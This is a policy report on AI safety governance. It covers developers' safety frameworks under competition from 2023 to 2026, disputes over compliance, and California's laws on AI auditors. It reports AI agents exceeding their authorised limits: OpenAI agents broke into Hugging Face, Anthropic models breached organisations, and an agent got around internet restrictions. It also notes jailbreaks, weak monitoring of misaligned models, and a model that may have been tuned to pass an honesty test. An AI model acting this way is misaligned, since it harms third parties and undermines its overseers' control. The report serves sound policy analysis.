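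Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, draw a more favourable lesson from the success of voluntary standards in earlier digital technologies. They argue that such standards, developed in an open process with many kinds of participants, are the best practical way to govern AI, given that ideal governance is out of reach. But many digital standards are self-enforcing because a device that doesn't follow them can't connect to other devices, whereas a developer that skips a safety test can still sell its model.

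### How AI commitments differ from food labels

Australian shoppers paid 80% more for free-range eggs than for cage eggs. AI buyers have no equally simple label to pay extra for, and they notice price and speed more easily than reliability. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, model the result. Two companies each choose between a fast, cheap AI model and a slower, more reliable one. A company that sells the reliable model can buy truthful certification, but only a share λ of users understand it. On average, users think the reliable model is better by

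λ*v* − *l*,

where *v* is the value of fewer errors and *l* is the cost of waiting. Suppose *v* is 10 and *l* is 3. If 20% of users understand the certificate, the reliable model seems worse by 1, although it is really better by 7. If half understand it, the model seems better by 2. Even that may not cover the cost of building it. In what Zhang and colleagues call a "quality trap", both companies sell the less reliable model although society would gain if one of them switched.

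Zhang and colleagues have no data, and they leave out lenient certifiers by assuming that certificates are always truthful. They also deal with errors that hurt the user, whereas a safeguard against misuse by others may be worth nothing to the user. Such a safeguard will probably earn an even smaller premium, which makes drift more likely.

Developers may have other reasons to keep a promise. Business customers sometimes insist on audits, and a private standard can help developers avoid government regulation. A summary by the RAI Institute, which works on AI certification, says a 2022 article by Auld and others lists three ways companies and campaigners use private standards: to fend off the state, to push it to act, and to set it an example. A standard that exists to fend off regulation loses its purpose once the threat of regulation fades.

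An unsafe AI system may harm people who never bought it. Askell and colleagues compare it to a car with faulty brakes, which can kill a pedestrian as well as the driver. Some food labels also protect those who don't buy the product, such as hens and coffee farmers, but these labels exist because some shoppers pay extra for their sake. Without such shoppers, harm to outsiders costs the developer little unless the law makes it pay, so standards are more likely to drift. The largest disasters are a partial exception because they would also hurt the developer and its staff. That gives the staff a personal reason to be strict, as kosher supervisors have when they certify food for their own communities.

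The United States has more than 17,000 certified organic farms, while a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. In the race model, fewer teams usually make the race safer. A small group can also watch one another, as the five largest kosher agencies do. But an auditor with five clients of equal size loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, so each client has more power over it than a single farm has over its certifier. A few large companies can also resist reform together. Open Philanthropy observes that animal welfare has improved more slowly in the American chicken industry than in the egg industry, which is less concentrated. Having few developers therefore makes cheating harder to hide from rivals, but may make it easier for developers to gradually weaken the rules together.

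Food standards go out of date slowly. A hen needs as much space today as it did in 2002, so anyone can see that a limit of 10,000 hens per hectare is looser than one of 1,500. AI systems keep changing, and a test written for one generation of models may reveal little about the next. A test left unchanged weakens, as fair trade's minimum price did when inflation outran it. But replacing the test gives developers another chance to lobby for easier terms, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the new one is stricter. AI standards are therefore more likely than food standards to loosen over time, and the loosening is harder to spot.

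AI systems are harder to audit than farms, where an inspector can count hens, measure a field or compare sales with the harvest. As Askell and colleagues explain, researchers don't fully understand how complex models reach their decisions, and nobody can test every possible input. An auditor may check the company's documents and procedures instead. That can miss the danger entirely, as it did at the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 people. According to Faveri and Auld, an auditor had assessed a factory there against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure.

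When experts disagree about what a safe system looks like, it is hard to tell a lenient auditor from an honest one, so audits are more likely to become lax over time. However, AI audits are easier to recheck than pollution audits, because a second auditor with full access can run the same tests on an exact copy of the model. The re-checkers in Gujarat had to measure a chimney whose emissions might have changed since the first visit.

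Food companies can recall a bad batch, as they did after the kosher vinegar scandal. Recall may be impossible after some AI failures, for example if the developer has published a model that anyone can copy. Askell and colleagues add that a catastrophe could cost more than a company or its insurer can pay. In the compliance condition, *F* can't exceed what the company has left to lose, so even an unlimited fine may be too small to deter it. Food scandals also led certifiers and lawmakers to tighten their checks. Smaller AI accidents may prompt similar changes, but if the first serious failure is irreversible, drift in the checking could continue unnoticed until then. The most important checks therefore have to come before release, when delay hurts the developer most.

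## AI developers' own safety frameworks under competition, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI adopted a similar one later that year, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. Each company wrote its own rules, tested its own models and judged its own compliance. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known promise, and critics had accused other developers of breaking theirs. But Anthropic and OpenAI had also interrupted some of their training because of safety failures.

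### What the companies promised

The frameworks have an if-then structure. Under Anthropic's original policy, if a model passed a certain capability level, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model (Anthropic 2026). It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such capable models would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

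The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. It can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. Until it has specified which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, it must "halt further development". A group of OpenAI's own leaders advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and top management can reject the advice.

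At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would set risk thresholds, tie safeguards to them and follow their own frameworks, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. The promises were voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline risked little more than embarrassment. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline.

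Holden Karnofsky, who later collected the case studies of other industries' standards, helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that once a company had publicly named the safeguards a model would need, he expected it to work hard to have them ready to avoid embarrassment. He also hoped that regulators would later require what companies were already doing.

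Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, credits its policy with better defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Many departments had to cooperate on filters that cost money to run and sometimes blocked harmless requests. He believes they would not have managed it without a public goal that the leadership supported. Other companies later introduced similar filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped that developers would compete to be safer, and it counts this as a success.

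### Permission to do less if a rival does

METR's 2023 introduction to these policies, which Karnofsky quotes, already suggested an exit clause for developers whose rivals pressed ahead dangerously. After trying everything else, including lobbying for regulation, such a developer might continue too, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

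OpenAI's version of 15 April 2025 has a milder clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that the rival has done this and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

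This prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, but they could still come close. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI's safeguards score 9 and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4, and if every developer had the same clause, safeguards across the industry could end up only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk may not stop this, because once criminals can easily misuse one dangerous model, a company can argue that a second adds little risk. The clause may be hard to use in practice, since developers know little about one another's safeguards, as Karnofsky notes.

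### Testing against the clock

OpenAI said it rewrote its framework in 2025 partly because of more frequent releases. Every covered model now goes through automated tests, and the internal safety group can ask for slower studies by human experts. Faster tests are not necessarily worse, and OpenAI planned periodic studies to check them. But some questions take a long time to answer, and Anthropic found, after supporting a laboratory trial on biological risks, that more powerful models become available before such studies are complete.

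Anthropic also checked its own record after the first year. Its published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that hurrying makes tests worse.

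A three-day delay is trivial, and few companies would have published it. The remedy is more interesting, because the company that had missed the deadline also had the power to move it. The policy has changed many times since:

| Date | Version | Selected changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Time allowed between full assessments rises from three months to six |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes |
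| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Promise to pause regardless of rivals ends, and regular risk reports begin |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | An oversight trust gains the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |

Version 2.2 took effect in the same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could not realistically have stopped sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model in the time available. He may be right, but Anthropic could change its own standard, while a farmer who could not meet a requirement in time would have had to persuade a standard-setter to change it.

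Nobody has a reliable figure for how often developers keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites, says that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that outside assessments of compliance remained limited. A list of suspected violations, such as the Midas Project's, can show how a company responds when a promise gets in the way of a release, but it cannot give a compliance rate because it does not show how many promises companies kept.

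### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed table

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In its safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said that it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and "activating the associated safeguards". It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

Before OpenAI widely uses a model rated High for cyber capability in-house, its framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning that the model works against its developers' intentions. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* report concedes that the existing monitoring would not meet the standard for internal use. The monitoring did not check the model's actions in real time, so it could not block a harmful one.

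The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, and therefore also breaking a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards in dispute only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

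The framework's list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. OpenAI's reading is possible, since one could argue that a safeguard is unnecessary when the risk listed beside it is absent. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

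Even under OpenAI's interpretation of the rule, someone had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this, and it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Hydroponic growers also benefited from a permissive interpretation of a rule, but they had to defend it before two courts. OpenAI itself interpreted the rule in dispute and released the model. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

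OpenAI's report also describes faults that the company decided to fix after release. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks that worked on all six forbidden requests in a set, and found six such jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of its test requests within 200 attempts. OpenAI judged that the testers' jailbreaks did not have to delay the launch, because it had other layers of protection. The British Retail Consortium, by contrast, makes food factories correct their faults before certification. Jailbreaks are harder to eliminate than faults such as dirty drains, though, and a similar rule for AI might block every release.

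### Gemini's score and Grok's honesty

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" (quoted by Gallagher). On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

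When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this then-unannounced model all along.

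The timing is only weak evidence, because a mode that spends longer on each answer can score higher without a new underlying model. If Google did run the further evaluations, its fault was failing to publish them. Its first answer is harder to defend, because the promise depends on performance regardless of the underlying model, and a rise from 31% to 85% is material in any ordinary sense of the word.

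xAI chose a rule that leaves less to interpretation. Under its August 2025 framework, it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models often do.

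A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside xAI's limit, much as many of the auditors' false readings in Gujarat were just inside the legal limit. It is impossible to tell from one score whether xAI had made the model more honest or had only prepared it for the test. The coding model is clearer evidence that a precise limit did not bind xAI, because the company could still decide which models the limit covered.

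### A separate framework for California

Anthropic endorsed California's law and, shortly before it took effect, published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, explains that the company keeps legal duties in separate documents so that its main policy can concentrate on the most important measures for the worst risks rather than cover every legal obligation. The policy also defines catastrophic risk differently from the law.

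Gallagher says the legally binding compliance framework is much less detailed than the policy and contains risk levels but no binding safeguards. On that account, the policy's detailed promises are not legally binding.

A law that enforces whatever a developer writes gives the developer a reason to commit to less in writing. Anthropic's decision is therefore understandable even if it intends to keep every promise in its main policy, because a lapse such as the three-day delay could otherwise break the law. Some organic farms also combine a legal minimum with a stricter voluntary label, but the Real Organic Project sets the requirements for its label, whereas Anthropic can rewrite both of its documents itself.

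### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to stop if it could not. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry differ most from its own commitments for the most capable models. It recommends that, if AI can do the work of large teams of top researchers, every developer make a strong case that even attackers backed by powerful states could not steal or misuse its models. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and published reports on the results. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations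 on its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
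| Every rival with such a model can make a strong case | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race against careless rivals. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions, so that is when a promise to delay is most needed.

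In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself against. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In the report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the dangers. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

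Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. They see a nearly complete version and may publish their criticisms. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, a problem also seen with food auditors. Anthropic selects them, though since April the trust has had to approve its choice. No current model required such a review when the policy took effect, but the company had begun trial reviews.

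Anthropic loosened its rules while improving some of the checking. Karnofsky admits that nothing in the text forces the reports to be good. He expects outsiders to compare different companies' reports and put pressure on the companies with weaker ones.

Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Version 3.1 made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

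### Why it changed the policy

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy itself, if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar concerns about slowing down alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

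Anthropic also said in its announcement that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by governments and rivals. American politics had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels on its own. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

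Anthropic could have defined AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) loosely enough to meet it easily, but it says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A quiet redefinition would have weakened the rules without showing up in compliance figures. Because Anthropic retreated openly, outsiders could at least see what had changed.

Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, presents it mainly as correcting a design mistake. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the required defences in that time without pausing, possibly for years. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leading ones would treat a pause as an opportunity. In the payoff table from the previous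 section, this amounts to setting *p*, the chance that a rival will also be careful, close to zero, which makes caution the losing choice in every version of that example.

Many readers felt that Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust. The abandoned commitments he lists include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

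Karnofsky answers that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy if rivals made no similar promises, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the stronger impression. His ties to Anthropic call for some caution. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to the company's president and had a financial interest in it through her.

In July 2024, before the reversal, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing firms that pay for expensive training would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

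### Whether the promise discouraged honest reporting

Karnofsky's most serious criticism of the old policy is that it distorted how Anthropic judged its own models. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

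The compliance condition shows why the pressure would grow. Here *c* is the cost of the pause that a company avoids by not declaring a threshold crossed, *q* is the chance that outsiders discover the truth, and *V* + *F* is what the company would then lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that *q* is 20% and the loss would be $5 billion, so the expected cost of a false report is $1 billion. If rivals pause too, the pause costs only $0.5 billion, and the company does better to report honestly. But if they continue and take customers, the pause costs $3 billion, and a false report becomes the cheaper choice. When a test result is unclear, a company can avoid declaring the threshold crossed without telling an outright lie.

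Anthropic's record is consistent with this account, though it is limited evidence. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which were affordable, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this conclusion was becoming harder to support and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would only have required a report on the risks of misalignment, which Anthropic published anyway.

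Neither decision shows what the company would have done if honesty had required a long pause, because the company changed the policy first. Outsiders could not have learned this from the company's own reports either. In Gujarat, researchers discovered the false readings only because they sent a second team to measure the same chimneys.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic has much less to lose from an honest report, because an alarming conclusion no longer stops development automatically. This should make the reports more truthful, but a truthful report protects fewer people if the company can publish it and continue development. Mandatory limits for all developers, or independent testers, could also reduce the temptation to under-report while keeping the automatic pause.

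### What caused the pauses of 2026

In the same February post, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Within months, two companies stopped some of their work, though mostly for short periods.

In July OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

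In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

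Specific failures explain most of this better than the frameworks do. The training pauses followed incidents, and a model that exceeds its limits can damage the developer's own systems and expose it to lawsuits. Safeguards against misuse mainly protect other people, so a developer has less reason of its own to delay for them. Public pressure probably mattered too. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had acknowledged its part in it, but the timing is not enough to separate the effect of public pressure from that of the failures themselves.

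OpenAI's framework seems to have played some part in another interruption. In August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But the announcement came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI would have had reason to tighten its controls under any policy.

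The attack also revived the February dispute. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly introduced the safeguards against misalignment for internal use. Nobody has shown that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI had interpreted its rule in a way that postponed protection against models acting on their own, and its models acted on their own within six months.

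Some developers now want to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other developers, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Admitting an evaluator sets a developer back far less than stopping alone, though that could change if the evaluator finds a reason to stop.

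## Laws and agreements on independent AI audits, 2025 to December 2026

Between September 2025 and September 2026, California enacted three laws relevant to AI safety audits, but none requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for auditors. In November 2026, a state report recommended compulsory audits. By then, six companies had promised President Trump that they would bring in external auditors, though they face no penalty for breaking that promise.

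The table compares these measures with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

| Measure | Who must have an audit | Whose standard | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who sees the findings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (law) | nobody | the developer's own framework | the developer, if it wants one | no rule for audit findings | up to $1 million per violation |
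| SB 813 (law) | nobody | methods the auditor proposes to the state | the developer | no rule | auditor loses state approval |
| AB 1405 (law) | nobody | recognised industry standards | the developer | the developer | auditor loses registration |
| November report (proposal) | large frontier developers | the state's | developer pays, state might assign | state regulators | auditor loses licence |
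| White House accord (voluntary) | six signatories | the companies' own | the company | a committee of its board | none |
| EU code (voluntary) | signatories with the most capable models | the developer's risk limits, within the code | the developer | the EU's AI Office | fines for breaking the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | companies that want a certificate | ISO's, for management processes | the company | the company | loss of the certificate |

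### The audits California dropped

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to undergo safety audits by outsiders, build an emergency shutdown and accept clearer legal liability for harm. Several of those developers fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

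SB 53 was the compromise that followed. One version would have made developers pay for an annual outside audit of whether they followed their own safety protocols. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the requirement would start later to give the new auditing industry time to grow. A second Assembly analysis gives the starting date as 2030 and lists the audits among the provisions lawmakers removed to meet opponents' concerns. Even if the audits had stayed in the bill, the first would have come about four years after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

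Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so each company both writes the standard and decides how much outsiders will check. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. *F* in the compliance condition is therefore small unless violations are numerous.

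Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The California bill exempts these assessments and incident reports from public records requests, so officials can use them to compare companies but customers and rivals can't. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report on how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat it.

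### The first year of SB 53

Illinois and New York have passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the idea behind them. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers may choose the wrong rules if they act early and may be too late if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows government bodies to check it.

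Checking has been harder to achieve than disclosure. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. But as CalMatters explains, an incident counts only if it involves deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers may injure nobody and do far less than $1 billion of damage, the law's threshold for a financial catastrophe, so the Hugging Face attack may not have needed a report. This is a serious gap in a law meant to gather evidence, because near misses are much more common than catastrophes and could show how to prevent them.

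California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He calls this a public nuisance and a breach of the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires him to prove that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, so he can avoid the kind of argument over wording that followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Before free-range eggs had a legal definition, Australian regulators similarly relied on a general ban on misleading claims to act against egg producers.

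OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. Whatever the court decides, a lawsuit like this begins only after something has gone wrong and outsiders have learned of it. In this case, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

### State approval for auditors

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to CalMatters' legislative database entry *SB 813* (2026). It lets an AI auditor apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become an independent verification organisation (IVO), which means that the agency recognises the auditor's expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

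Under an early version of the bill, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have written their own plans for reducing risk and certified AI models against them. A developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate as a defence to liability. A second version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

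An audit is worth much less to a developer if it only improves the odds in court than if it defeats every claim. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $500 million lawsuit and a 50% chance of losing it, for an expected loss of $5 million a year. A certificate that defeated every claim would save that $5 million, so the developer would pay $2 million for one. If the audit only lowered the chance of losing to 40%, it would save $1 million and wouldn't be worth buying at the same price.

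The audit could even hurt the developer in court. If the auditor found a fault and the company ignored it, the injured person's lawyers would want to show the jury the report. The legal publisher Mondaq says that the final wording is unclear but that courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour. It also advises investors to ask about AI companies' audits, which could create some demand for audits apart from their use in court.

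But the early version also had a serious flaw. Each certifier would have chosen its own approach to risk, so a developer could have looked for the one with the easiest plan and still received legal protection. Lawmakers also reduced the reward for this kind of shopping when they made the certificate less valuable. A later version of the bill would have required a state commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, the agency must instead consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

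To become an IVO, an auditor must show that it has qualified staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. A developer may pay an IVO market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule doesn't stop a developer that dislikes the result from hiring another auditor the next year.

An auditor may also depend on a developer for more than its fee. When the nonprofit METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Its report still described the conduct of OpenAI's agents in embarrassing detail, so the free access evidently did not keep METR silent. But few nonprofits could have paid for that much access.

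Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding, but it does not have to include the results of its assessments. The agency can suspend or end an IVO's status for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The law expressly makes hiring an IVO optional, and the agency can't penalise a developer for choosing not to hire one.

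### A register of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, applies to auditors whether or not they seek IVO status. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, and their reports must cover the results, ways to fix any faults, and anything they could not examine because they lacked access. The last requirement is useful because an AI developer may let an auditor query a model but not see how the company trained it.

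The law requires the auditor to give this report to the client but has no provision for giving it to the state or the public, so a developer that receives a bad report can keep it private. Even under the old system, pollution auditors in Gujarat had to send copies of their reports to the regulator.

Lawmakers also loosened the rules on conflicts of interest before passing the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for twelve months after an audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. A former employee of a developer must wait a year after leaving before auditing work they were responsible for there. Auditors also can't assess systems they helped to design.

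Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and an auditor can't punish its staff for doing so. The state may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants instead follow their profession's rules, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them. But the law does not provide for routine re-checks like those done on audits in Gujarat. Clients receive the reports and have little reason to complain about lenient ones, so the state will depend mainly on whistleblowers to discover weak audits.

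### A sound process and a safe model

The two laws define a covered audit as one that examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 had defined it as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and security. The change shifts the audit's focus from what the AI does to how the company is run. IVOs can still assess a model's risks directly, but nothing requires a developer to request such an assessment.

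The best-known standard for such processes is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. Under it, an organisation writes a policy for managing AI, decides who is responsible, assesses risks and effects on people, keeps records, carries out internal audits, and corrects problems. An outside certifier can then confirm that the organisation does these things. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including the skills their auditors need, and an accreditor can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent.

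Neither standard sets a limit on what a model may do. Suppose a developer's procedure requires staff to spend five days trying to make each new model help with a cyberattack, and requires a named manager to approve the release of any model the staff rate above medium risk. The auditor finds records of the five days and the manager's signature, so the company keeps its certificate. But five days may have been too short to find the worst weaknesses, or the manager may have approved a dangerous model. A company could also make a safe model and fail the audit because it kept poor records. A certificate covers only the parts of the business named in it.

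The American organic rule is also a process standard, but it sets many of the specific requirements, such as which pesticides a farmer may use. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose most of its own criteria for acceptable risk. An honest, thorough auditor can therefore confirm that a company consistently applies weak criteria.

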